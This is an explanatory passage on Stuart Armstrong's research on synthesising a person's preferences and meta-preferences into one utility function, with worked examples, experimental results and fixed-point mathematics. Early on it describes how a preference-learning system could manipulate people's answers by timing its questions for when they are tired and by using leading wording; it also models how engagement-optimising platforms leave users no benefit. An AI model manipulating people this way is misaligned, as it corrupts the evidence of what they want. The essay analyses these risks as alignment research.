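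In practice, Armstrong expects a system to get one or two answers before the questions change her attitude to the violin. It would have to learn from her other purchases that she pays more in the evening, and adjust a single answer to account for that. A reader objected that people usually trust their opinions more after longer thought, so perhaps the early answers are the distorted ones. That seems right if the questions reminded her of what violins cost, but not if they merely wore her down.

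Asking people about their meta-preferences is particularly likely to create the preferences being asked about, because people have thought so little about them. If Martin had never considered his reaction to accents, asking him "Do you wish it bothered you less?" might give him that wish, and asking "Do you trust your instincts about people?" might give him the opposite one. Armstrong lists several ways a system could exploit this. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or use ambiguous or leading language. It could also choose between cases that are formally similar but provoke different reactions, such as diverting a train so that it kills one person and pushing someone in front of it.

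It would be safer to use evidence that the system could not have influenced, but there would be little of it, since Martin may have mentioned his wish only once in the past year. The system could try to infer what he would have said if asked, but it would have to choose the question, and that choice might determine his answer.

Some questions about a person's preferences may not have a single answer to predict. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers what a person would want if he became poor. His preferences might depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or one dubious investment had made him poor. His present opinion about being poor is a real preference, but it may change if he becomes poor.

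### Choosing rules and then breaking them

The wish to be consistent is easier to study, because an experimenter can state exactly what consistency requires. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One was transitivity, and another was the rule Morgenbesser broke when he ordered his pie. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that this decision might determine their payment. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to detect people who would accept any rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires preferences that run in a circle, like the stamp collector's. About 85% of subjects chose each standard rule, and about 10% chose each opposite.

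Subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. They broke a rule 30% of the time when they had chosen it and 24% of the time when they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody could have told from the lottery choices alone who had endorsed which rule.

Finally, subjects saw each rule they had chosen next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

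| Response to an inconsistency | Standard rules (468 cases) | Opposite rules (124 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the inconsistency | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that were still inconsistent | 3% | 11% |

When subjects restored consistency by changing one or the other, they sided with a standard rule 79% of the time and with an opposite rule 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. They assume that the revised decisions are closer to what people want because subjects had more information when they made them. This normative assumption is reasonable for lotteries but would be less safe for Martin, because showing him his shortlists beside a rule against prejudice would remind him of what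 other people expect as well as inform him.

The 37% of cases that subjects left alone are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them. For a given rule, subjects left 31% of inconsistencies in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference too could be chance. Some subjects may not have understood how the rule applied. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a follow-up to this research, people may also keep their violations on purpose because they consider them rational. A learner would have to distinguish these cases, since a tired person might welcome a correction that someone who broke the rule deliberately would resent.

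An online version with 500 participants gave weaker results. It tested a standard rule called independence, under which someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A after both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Three quarters of participants chose this rule and one quarter chose its opposite. Participants who had broken independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31% and 22%. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those with above-average scores were evenly divided. Some participants may have deferred to a rule only because it was on the screen. People's revisions under questioning therefore seem to be poor evidence of their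 meta-preferences unless they are paying attention and understand the question.

### What a long session shows

Online platforms collect far more behaviour than any laboratory, but almost none of the data includes what users think of their own behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

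Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. She sees a series of posts or videos, each worth v on average to her forward-looking self while she is still interested. The time she spends on each would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she is still interested. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, which happens with probability p, she goes on to the next one whether she is still interested or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits at all, her expected benefit and the expected number of items are

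benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time while she is interested, and the second covers the time after that, when she gets nothing from the items but can't yet stop. Her forward-looking self foresees this and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Take v = 1.2 and W = 1, and let the platform change the other two numbers.

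| Content | p | q | Length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 2.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 1.0 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.67 | 0.90 | 12 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.917 | 12 | 2.4 |

A platform that measures only the length of her sessions can't distinguish the last two rows, though she gains nothing in one and is better off than ever in the other. As the platform makes its content more moreish, engagement rises steadily up to the level in the third row, beyond which she stops visiting and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

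More moreish content can be good for her, up to a point. If v also rises as content becomes more moreish, say from 1.2 to 1.6 as p goes from 0 to 1, her benefit peaks at 3 when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. A platform that kept making content more moreish until sessions lasted about 15 items would bring her benefit back to zero, but its data would show only that sessions had become longer.

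In this model, the forward-looking self alone decides whether to visit, so we can infer from her return that she expects some benefit, but not how much. That inference depends on treating the forward-looking self's preferences as her real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly do. This is probably right for most people who regret their evenings online, but it would be wrong for someone who thinks she plans too much and is glad when silly videos distract her.

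An assistant that worked for the user instead of the platform would face the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a user's feed. If it has only her past clicks to work from, it too will favour whatever keeps her on the platform longest. If she asked for fewer celebrity stories but kept clicking on them, it would have to decide whether her request or her clicks showed what she wanted. A chatbot has the same choice to make when someone asks for blunt criticism but gives the highest ratings to praise.

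### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's behaviour can also mislead a system if she doesn't yet know what she likes. A new subscriber to a film service may experiment with a western, two comedies and a documentary before she discovers that she prefers thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person if it sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them.

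The answer depends on how she learns. Suppose an observer knows only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well at picking films for her by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. The observer's total error will be at most one point more than her own. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much she likes everything else. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable, which would matter if the service ran out of thrillers.

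The observer can learn more if she never settles completely on her favourite. In their other model, she chooses each option with a probability that rises with her current estimate of its value, and her estimates approach the truth. Because she still sometimes chooses options other than her favourite, the observer can reconstruct her scores from how often she chooses each one. If she ends up choosing thrillers 88% of the time and comedies 12%, thrillers are about two points ahead, by the same formula as before.

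These results allow for one kind of imperfect planner, a person who starts out ignorant and improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues still assume that she is learning to satisfy a fixed reward function and will come to act on it. Someone who tries his first cigarettes at eighteen and soon smokes twenty a day fits that description. The observer would conclude that he had discovered what he likes, and could not tell that he wishes he had never started smoking.

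## Combining preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function

Suppose a system has watched Martin, listened to him, made some sensible normative assumptions and listed what he wants. The list includes his aversion to foreign accents, his wish to be rid of it, his fondness for his colleagues and his hopes for the firm, each with an estimate of how strongly he holds it. The system still can't determine which applicants to shortlist, because different items on the list favour different people. Armstrong proposes to turn the list into a single utility function. He calls the procedure synthesis and its result U_H, where H stands for the human. He published a first version in 2018 and a fuller one in his 2019 research agenda.

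### Why one function, and how good it must be

Armstrong's main reason for building a utility function is stability, though he does not claim that people have one. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argued that inconsistent preferences waste value, so people who learn to change their own preferences will feel pressure to make them consistent. The stamp collector, for example, could stop losing money by breaking her cycle, but chance might decide which ranking she ended up with. Armstrong would rather carefully choose a stable end point than let people drift to one. He also values utility functions because they can be applied in new situations, as when a system uses what it learned from a woman's rides to work to plan her route in a new city.

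Stability does little to narrow the choice of utility function, since a function that gives every outcome the same score is perfectly stable. Some critics also reject utility functions altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for instance, objects that they neglect values that may have no common measure.

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong asks only that a synthesis be adequate. This means that it must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and that any strong preference or meta-preference must strongly influence the result unless the person's other preferences point strongly the other way. He thinks earlier attempts failed because they aimed for elegance. Hedonic utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by pleasure and pain alone, gives an answer to everything but ignores most of what people care about. The many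 papers on the trolley problem, about when one may kill one person to save several, are thorough but cover very little. An adequate synthesis can be untidy, and in *A theory of human values* Armstrong allows that someone might say the result "doesn't really fit together as I'd like".

### The steps of the synthesis

Armstrong's procedure starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes in thought between situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held fixed. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema might prefer to go with a friend. He pictures the film, himself and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else in the universe affects that picture. Such a preference can't score whole outcomes by itself, so the procedure combines many of them into U_H in five steps.

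1. Collect the person's partial preferences, with a weight for each.
2. Group similar ones together, and extend each group so that it compares all possible outcomes in that one respect.
3. Put the groups on a common scale.
4. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, starting with the highest-order ones.
5. Multiply each preference by its final weight and add them up.

In the second step, a fear of being mugged in a particular alley becomes an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. Meta-preferences can already help here, because a person who wishes to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and a system could use that idea to decide which of her preferences belong together. The third step is necessary because people do not express all their wants in the same units. The best evidence of how those wants compare is how people trade one against another. Armstrong would also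 reduce the weight of preferences about situations far from ordinary life, such as what to do if plants were conscious. He acknowledges that the person may feel completely certain about such a case, so the reduction is an assumption of the procedure, not something learned from her.

All of this requires the system to determine what a person's thoughts are about. It can't use a wish to be rich until it can determine what "rich" refers to, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong suggests treating a pattern in someone's brain as standing for wealth if it predicts how wealthy the people she thinks about are. He warns that one could pick a contrived enough pattern to match almost anything. Many concepts also lose their clear meaning outside familiar settings. People who want "natural" food usually assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and Armstrong would carry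 over their wishes for those qualities to a world where "natural" no longer means much.

One reader of the agenda said that he valued positive conscious experience but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and did not see how standard machine learning could extend his preference. Armstrong replied that this was a problem with grounding, not with the second step, and agreed that standard machine learning could not solve it. He was right about where the problem lies, but it is still as serious, because every later step takes grounded preferences as its input. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that identifying people's preferences is the most important part of the project, though readers have stronger opinions about how to combine them.

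### Bacon or slimness

The fourth and fifth steps are easy to state if each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it, which rules out cycles of endorsement. Let w0(v) be the weight of a preference v before any meta-preference acts on it, and let e(u, v) be how far a higher preference u approves of v, with disapproval counted as negative. The final weight is

w(v) = max(0, w0(v) + Σ w(u) × e(u, v)),

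where the sum runs over all the preferences above v, and "max" replaces a negative total with zero. If R_v(x) is how well an outcome x satisfies v by itself, then

U_H(x) = Σ w(v) × R_v(x),

where this sum runs over the first-order preferences.

Armstrong's example is again the dieter. To use invented figures, suppose his taste for bacon has a weight of 0.6 and his wish to be slim a weight of 0.5. He also disapproves of his taste for bacon, rating it at −0.5, and this meta-preference has a weight of 0.4. The weight of bacon falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, and the weight of slimness stays at 0.5.

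| | Bacon | Slimness | Score before | Score after | Score if bacon counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always indulging | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Never indulging | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The compromise is best both before and after the adjustment, but the meta-preference makes eating bacon every day worse than giving it up, when before it was better. In the last column, a meta-preference simply overrules whatever it disapproves of, which makes never indulging the best option. This fails Armstrong's test of adequacy, because the dieter's strongest preference has no influence, even though only a weaker wish to be slim and a half-hearted disapproval oppose it.

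The outcome also depends on how well the system measures disapproval. If the dieter's disapproval of his taste were −1 instead of −0.5, bacon's weight would be 0.2. Never indulging would then score 0.50, compared with 0.49 for the compromise.

Armstrong expects adding preferences together to produce compromises without any special rule, because people's preferences are very rarely exactly opposed. He imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games. The dieter's compromise wins for the same kind of reason, since it gives him 70% of each thing he wants. A weighted sum favors a compromise only when it is better than splitting the difference. If eating bacon half the time gave the dieter only half of each thing, it would score 0.55 before the adjustment and 0.45 after it. Eating bacon every day would then score highest in the first case,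 and eating none would score highest in the second.

Armstrong makes a partial exception for preferences about the kind of person one is, which he considers more fragile than preferences about the world. By default he would combine preferences about oneself using a smoothed minimum, a formula whose result depends mainly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose a man wants to be a good father and a good musician. Scores of 9 and 1 on these preferences have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5 but a lower minimum, so the smoothed minimum favours 5 and 5.

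When there are more than two levels, the system has to start at the highest and work down. Suppose the dieter suspects that he got his dislike of his own appetite from magazines, and has a third-order preference against that dislike, with a weight of 0.3 and a score of −0.5. This reduces the weight of the meta-preference from 0.4 to 0.25, so bacon's weight falls only to 0.475. A system that adjusted bacon's weight first would have used the full 0.4 and given too much influence to an attitude the dieter partly disowns.

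### Why weights stop at zero

Armstrong distinguishes disapproving of a preference from favouring its opposite. A man who says "I'm not worried about my weight" rejects the wish to be slim, but he doesn't want to be fat. Suppose his remaining wish to be slim has a weight of 0.5, and he has a meta-preference with a weight of 0.8 that rates that wish at −1. Adding these gives slimness a weight of 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.3, and a system that used this number would try to make him fatter. Because weights can't go below zero, the system instead ignores slimness when it plans his meals.

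An actor preparing to play a heavy man is different, because his wish to gain weight is a preference in its own right, with a positive weight of, say, 0.8 on being fat. If he also has the same wish to be slim, weighted at 0.5, he wants on balance to gain weight, and the floor at zero does not stop the system from helping him.

The floor also gives the right result for Martin, since a strong wish to lose his aversion should make him indifferent to accents, not make him prefer foreign ones. Meta-preferences need the floor too. Without it, a third-order preference strong enough to push the dieter's meta-preference down to −0.2 would turn its disapproval of bacon into approval, since −0.2 × −0.5 is +0.1. His preference for bacon would then get more weight merely because he distrusted his reason for wanting to reduce it.

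Because the rule adds to weights rather than multiplying them, it can also help the miser who wishes he had generous impulses. If his wish has a weight of 0.6 and an approval score of 0.5 for generosity, the weight of generosity rises from zero to 0.3, though someone must still decide what that generosity consists of.

### The sorting robot

Armstrong works through the whole procedure for an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") that arrive on a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square to the right each step, and anything that reaches the end leaves the room for good. The robot was trained sloppily, so its preferences are inconsistent. It gives slightly different answers when a question is phrased differently, and it cares less about bleggs than about rubes. The rules below are Armstrong's, but the numbers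 are invented for illustration.

| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| The right bin over the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| The right bin over the floor | 9 | 6 |
| The floor over the wrong bin | 9 | 6 |
| The floor over the belt | 2 | 0 |
| Not moving one square along the belt | 1 | 1 |

Each blegg weight in the first four rows is the rube weight minus 3. Subtracting 3 from 2 would give a negative number, so the robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt.

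The rube weights contradict one another. Moving a rube from the wrong bin to the right one is worth 12 when the robot compares the bins directly, but 18 when you add up its comparisons of each bin with the floor. The synthesis chooses the scores that best fit all the comparisons at once. If the floor scores zero and fit is measured by squared error, a rube scores 7 in the right bin and −7 in the wrong one, a difference of 14. The corresponding scores for bleggs are 5 and −5.

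The belt gives odder results. Nothing connects bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, so Armstrong's default gives both groups the same average score. On a belt of four squares, a blegg then scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 from left to right. A blegg on the first square therefore scores higher than one on the floor, although the robot never expressed that preference. Armstrong agrees that common sense would not allow positive scores here, and suggests that the robot would also find them unjustified.

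Armstrong then gives the robot two meta-preferences. One, with a weight of 3, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It reduces the weights of the two preferences about the belt from 2 and 1 to zero. This removes the loss of about 3.6 points for a rube that left the room, even though that loss is larger than the meta-preference's weight. Armstrong notes that this may look surprising, and explains that meta-preferences act on the weights of preferences, not on the resulting scores.

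His explanation is correct. The belt's effect disappeared because it came from several preferences that were each too weak to survive. If the system had grouped them into one preference against losing rubes, with a weight of 3.6, a weight of 0.6 would have remained. This is a weakness of the method, because whether a meta-preference eliminates something can depend on how finely the second step divides it, which may have nothing to do with what the robot wants.

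The other meta-preference is for treating rubes and bleggs symmetrically. It has a weight of 1, so it lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1. The first three rows become 11, 8 and 8 for rubes and 10, 7 and 7 for bleggs, and the scores for the right bin become 6.3 and 5.7. A weight of 1.5 would have made them equal. This seems a sensible way to handle a moderate wish for fairness, since the robot becomes fairer but still prefers rubes.

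Armstrong also uses the robot to show how a meta-preference can correct a mistaken belief about oneself. A second robot joins the first, which says before the work starts that it does not care which of them does the sorting. Once they are working, it wants to have contributed at least as much as the other. If the first robot has a meta-preference for being judged by its later preferences, the synthesis uses those, even though the robot wrongly predicted that its preferences would not change.

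### Preferences about the synthesis itself

People can also care about how the synthesis works. Philosophers might want higher-order preferences to count for more, and someone else might want the system to discount anything she is unsure about. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences about synthesis. He lets them change how preferences are combined, but not set what the final function looks like. So he allows "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple."

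A system can apply the first demand to each item on the list before it adds anything up. If the dieter's taste for bacon counts as simple and the bonus is 0.1, its weight goes from 0.6 to 0.7. The second demand concerns the total, so the system would have to compare finished functions to satisfy it, and the simplest ones leave out most of a person's preferences. Some people want this. Armstrong has met total utilitarians (people who want the greatest possible sum of welfare) who think even 0.01% of some other value would spoil the result. His rule overrules such people, and he says that designers who override a person's views about the synthesis should at least know that they are doing it.

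He would use the standard procedure to combine meta-preferences about synthesis, even if those meta-preferences reject that procedure. He is willing to let them determine more of their own synthesis if someone finds a method that always reaches a result and does not let some preferences boost themselves through feedback.

The robot example shows how much can depend on the default weight. Suppose the robot's answers about rubes vary by 3 points from one phrasing to another and its answers about bleggs by 1, and it wants the system to subtract this variation from every weight. After the system subtracts it from the weights that the robot's other meta-preferences have already adjusted, the right bin is worth 4.3 for a rube and 5 for a blegg. Armstrong mixes this version with the standard one, according to the weight of the meta-preference and a default weight for the standard procedure. If the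 default weight is three times the meta-preference's weight, rubes score 5.8 and bleggs 5.5. If it is a third of the meta-preference's weight, rubes score 4.8 and bleggs 5.2. When the robot has time to save only one object from the end of the belt, the default weight decides which one it saves, and none of the robot's preferences determine what that weight should be.

Armstrong concedes in his agenda that there are many such free choices. He hopes they don't matter much and that every reasonable version will avoid disaster. *Moral as a preference label* similarly holds that a method cannot work if it needs constant tweaking to get past small problems of definition. It should make little difference, for example, whether the system classifies "everyone should know their own history" as a moral preference. By that standard, saving a blegg instead of a rube is tolerable. But the robot's world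 contains no disasters, so the example can't show that the choices are equally harmless for a person. *New year, new research agenda post* aims instead for a principled way to model people's higher-order preferences, including those about how they want to be modelled. Armstrong remarks that working through the robot example suggested a cleaner way of combining partial preferences.

He also doubts that many people have strong views about how to settle contradictions between methods of synthesis. He suspects that those who do mostly want to benefit a particular first-order preference. If he is right, a system should be suspicious when a man who loves bacon argues that simple preferences deserve extra weight. Rational reflection may be an exception. *Toy model #6* explains that the agenda treats using reason to settle conflicts as just another meta-preference about synthesis, but suggests that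 making it an explicit part of the process might be better.

### Whether U_H is found or built

Armstrong says that he synthesises U_H rather than learning it, because he thinks people have no finished utility function in their heads for a system to discover. A reader of the agenda concluded that once someone has specified the procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. This makes it hard to say what would count as a mistaken synthesis.

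Factual errors are the easiest case. If a woman wants to date someone only because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, U_H will include her wishes for happiness and respect and will count against the relationship. Disasters are harder to define, and Armstrong relies partly on the person's general preferences to prevent them. A bad extrapolation of her views on pain and autonomy might favour killing everybody, but her strong preference against killing everybody would push the synthesis away from that. He admits that some concerns about the whole result do not fit the format of preferences and weights, and suggests that people check U_H against a few of these concerns before using it.

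Armstrong accepts that, even with these protections, a bigoted person's U_H will be bigoted. A recruiter who shared Martin's aversion but not his wish to lose it would get a utility function that favours native accents, unless another of the recruiter's preferences opposed this.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, may say there is a correct function to find. Armstrong replies that no realist theory comes with an effective method for finding it, so it would be dangerous to proceed as if one did. In *A theory of human values*, he says he would defer to a particular metaethics if someone gave compelling reasons to follow it.

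He is equally wary of reflective equilibrium, in which people refine their preferences and apply them to themselves until the preferences and meta-preferences agree. Someone with completely flat preferences is already in equilibrium. He also fears that many minds with very different starting points would end up with similar preferences, which he takes as a sign that the process discards most of what they cared about. A realist could instead take the convergence as a sign that they had discovered something independent of them, much as different instruments agree on the height of a mountain. Convergence alone can't show which reading is right, because simplification and discovery would both produce it.

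Armstrong's view fits questions that reflection could settle in several ways, such as the dieter's question about liposuction, better than questions that reflection would settle in only one way. A synthesis will usually have to answer both kinds, and it would help the person to know which parts of U_H depended on the designers' choices.

### Attempts to put it into practice

In 2019, Armstrong gave his approach a little over a 10% chance of being a workable route to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would be useful elsewhere. A real U_H would draw on millions of answers to questions nobody had asked, so any system could only approximate it. Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation would rule out the worst outcomes, because a very intelligent AI can see, as people can, that nobody wants to end all human contact to prevent heartbreak. A reader objected that the synthesis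 was supposed to be separate from the AI, so the AI's intelligence could not ensure that the synthesis was sound. Armstrong answered that designers would give the AI a definition of U_H and valid ways to approximate it, though he said both needed more research.

The robot does not test that argument. Armstrong looked for a suitable agent in the machine learning literature, found no good one, and assumed that a learning algorithm would recognise which differences between the robot's answers were noise. In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried the procedure on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. He compared many of them by feeling, using whatever criteria came to mind first, and did not try to repeat the exercise in other moods. He concluded that making such a ranking is a process of construction with no single clear outcome. He was less happy with the meta-preferences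 he had used, because one was partly subconscious and another looked more like an ordinary preference. If he could not categorise his own attitudes to a film series correctly, a system would have trouble doing so for someone's attitudes to family or religion.

Language models may make the first step easier. *Research notes Oct 2024* (Case, 2024) describes an early prototype that combines a language model with older AI techniques to draw out one person's preferences in both words and numbers. Collecting preferences doesn't settle what to do with the meta-preferences among them.

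Armstrong later turned to concept extrapolation, the problem of how a system should extend a concept beyond the examples it learned from. The robot already faces this problem when purple cubes appear on its belt. It could ignore them, count each as part of a rube, or put them in a spare bin. A purple icosahedron is harder because its colour is halfway between red and blue and its shape between a cube and an egg. Armstrong's robot treats it as closer to a rube because of its sharp edges, but he notes that a robot with different associations might call it a blegg.

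## Meta-preferences that refer to themselves

Armstrong's synthesis starts with the highest-order preferences and works down, so every meta-preference has its final weight before it acts on anything else. This works only if no preference refers to itself or to anything above it, but some do. For example, a woman may think that simple rules about what to want should count for less than complicated ones. Her opinion is itself a simple rule about what to want, so it applies to itself. The system would need the opinion's final weight to calculate how much the opinion reduces that weight.

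Armstrong also gives an example of a preference that is self-reinforcing, unlike the woman's self-undermining opinion about slogans. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so if it gives extra weight to simple preferences, it also strengthens itself. Loops can run through several preferences too. Martin wants both to be free of prejudice and to trust his instincts about people. If he distrusts his instincts because of the prejudice in them, but dislikes the self-scrutiny that getting rid of prejudice would require, each wish counts against the other. Each then indirectly affects its own weight, even though neither refers to itself.

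### Weights on both sides of the equation

The rule for adjusting weights looks the same as before:

w(v) = max(0, w0(v) + Σ w(u) × e(u, v)).

But the sum now runs over all the person's preferences, including v itself, so the final weights appear on both sides of the equation. The system can no longer calculate them one at a time and has to find a set of weights that satisfies the equation for every preference at once. Such a set is a fixed point, because recalculating the weights from the equation leaves them unchanged. A few small cases, with invented numbers, show what can happen.

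Suppose the woman's opinion about slogans starts with a weight of 1 and its disapproval applies fully to itself, so that e = −1. The equation becomes w = max(0, 1 − w). If weights must be either 0 or 1, it has no solution. At a weight of 1, the opinion reduces its own weight to 0, but at 0 it has no influence, so its weight returns to 1. If weights can also take values in between, the solution is w = 1/2, which seems a fair description of somebody who half trusts her own rule.

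The system might still fail to find this answer. A natural method is to start with the original weight and recalculate until it stops changing, but here the weight alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. If it starts at 0.9, it alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. Moving only halfway towards each new value would solve the problem in this case. Milder disapproval does not require this change. With e = −0.5, the successive weights are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and they settle at 2/3.

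A single preference that refers only to itself has weight w = w0 / (1 − e) whenever e is below 1. A self-undermining preference therefore never reduces its own weight to zero. Even with e = −9, it keeps a tenth of its original weight.

The same formula shows how self-reinforcing preferences grow. A wish for a simple moral system with w0 = 1 ends up with a weight of 2 if e = 0.5 and 10 if e = 0.9. At e = 1 the equation becomes w = 1 + w, which has no finite solution. If a man has no wish for a simple moral system (w0 = 0), but the wish would fully endorse itself if he had it (e = 1), the equation becomes w = max(0, w), which holds for every weight from zero upwards. A system that accepted any solution could give this wish a weight of a thousand, although the man has never felt it.

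Martin's two wishes can also have more than one consistent set of final weights. If each starts at 1 and counts against the other with e = −1, each final weight must equal 1 minus the other. Every split that adds up to 1 is then consistent, whether it gives both wishes 1/2 or gives everything to one of them. But if his wish to be free of prejudice starts at 1 and his wish to trust his instincts starts at 0.9, the only fixed point gives the first a weight of 1 and the second 0. The system could easily misjudge either starting weight by 0.1, and that error would decide which wish gets all the weight.

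With stronger disapproval (e = −2) and both wishes starting at 1, there are three fixed points: both wishes at 1/3, or either wish at 1 and the other at 0. The equal split is unstable. If the system starts from 0.34 and 0.33, repeated recalculation takes it to 1 and 0.

### When a fixed point exists

Graded weights help because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose every weight must lie between 0 and some maximum, and small changes in the old weights make only small changes in the recalculated ones. The theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, however many preferences there are. With a single preference, this is visible on a graph of the recalculated weight against the old one. The line starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below the maximum on the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two weights are equal. All-or-nothing weights give only two points on the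 graph, with no line between them that has to meet the diagonal.

If every endorsement is negative or zero, no weight can rise above its starting value. The starting values then serve as the maximum, so there is always at least one consistent set of weights. Positive endorsements can push weights up without limit, so designers who want to guarantee a consistent set have to impose a maximum. But a maximum of 10 would give a weight of 10 to any preference with e = 1, whether it started at 0.1 or at 5, so it would no longer matter how strongly the person felt.

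Brouwer's theorem does not give the number of fixed points or a way to find them, but a stronger condition does. Suppose the absolute values of the endorsements each preference receives add up to at most k, where k is some number below 1. Recalculation is then a contraction, so each round shrinks the largest difference between two sets of weights to at most k times its previous size. There is exactly one fixed point, and repeated recalculation converges to it from any starting weights. If k is 0.5, ten rounds reduce an error to less than a thousandth of its original size.

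Martin's wishes meet this condition if the disapproval between them is only −0.5 in each direction. Starting weights of 1 and 0.9 then settle at about 0.73 and 0.53, so a small error in measuring the starting weights no longer determines which wish survives.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of preferences grows, since ten endorsements of 0.2 add up to 2. The condition doesn't matter where there is no loop, because working down from the top gives a single answer however strong the endorsements are. Within a loop, designers could scale down the endorsements until the condition held, but that would weaken opinions the person may hold strongly, just to make the calculation easier.

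### Averaging over every order

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* calculates the weights of preferences without looking for a fixed point. Armstrong first sets every preference's endorsement of itself to zero. He then puts the preferences in some order and calculates their weights one at a time, counting only endorsements from earlier preferences. He repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

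Whichever of Martin's two wishes comes first keeps its weight of 1 and reduces the other to 0, so each averages 1/2. If the starting weights are 1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. When disapproval is this strong, small differences in the starting weights therefore affect the result much less than they do with the fixed point.

The two approaches also give different results for longer loops. Suppose a man's wish to be loyal makes him disapprove of his wish to be impartial, his wish to be impartial makes him disapprove of his wish to be easy-going, and his wish to be easy-going makes him disapprove of his wish to be loyal. All three wishes start with a weight of 1, and e = −1. The only fixed point gives each a weight of 1/2. If the wishes are taken in order, two keep their full weight and one drops to zero whatever the order, so averaging over the orders gives each 2/3. Each order ignores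 at least one of the three disapprovals, because the wish behind it comes too late to count.

| Case | Fixed point | Average over orders |
|---|---|---|
| One preference that disapproves of itself, e = −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One that approves of itself, e = 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Two that disapprove of each other, e = −1 | Any split adding up to 1 | 1/2 each |
| Two that approve of each other, e = 0.5 | 2 each | 1.25 each |
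| Two that approve of each other, e = 1 | None | 1.5 each |
| A loop of three disapprovals, e = −1 | 1/2 each | 2/3 each |

Averaging also changes the result when there is no loop. The dieter's meta-preference reduced the weight of bacon from 0.6 to 0.4. In half of the possible orders, the preference for bacon comes before the meta-preference and keeps its original weight of 0.6. The average is 0.5, so the meta-preference has only half its proper effect. A system could avoid this by working from the top wherever it can and averaging only within loops.

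Setting self-endorsement to zero also has a limited effect, because similar wishes can still strengthen one another. A wish for a simple moral system can't strengthen itself directly, but the same person may want few principles, short principles and principles that are easy to teach. These wishes are all simple themselves, so each may endorse the others. If ten such wishes each start at 1 and fully endorse the rest, then whatever order they are taken in, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, the third 4, and the tenth 512. The average is about 102. Whether a preference can inflate itself therefore depends on whether the system records it as one wish or as ten. The same problem arose with the sorting robot, whose concern about the belt disappeared because the system had divided it into small pieces.

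The number of orders also grows quickly. Ten preferences can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two billion billion, so a real system would have to average over a random sample. Armstrong tells readers who dislike mathematics to skip the method, because "there is no real insight here". He wanted a procedure that always finishes, and this one does.

### Forbidding loops

Logicians have long known that sentences can cause similar problems. "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false, so it behaves like a self-undermining preference with all-or-nothing weights. Bertrand Russell responded by arranging propositions in levels and allowing each to refer only to those below it.

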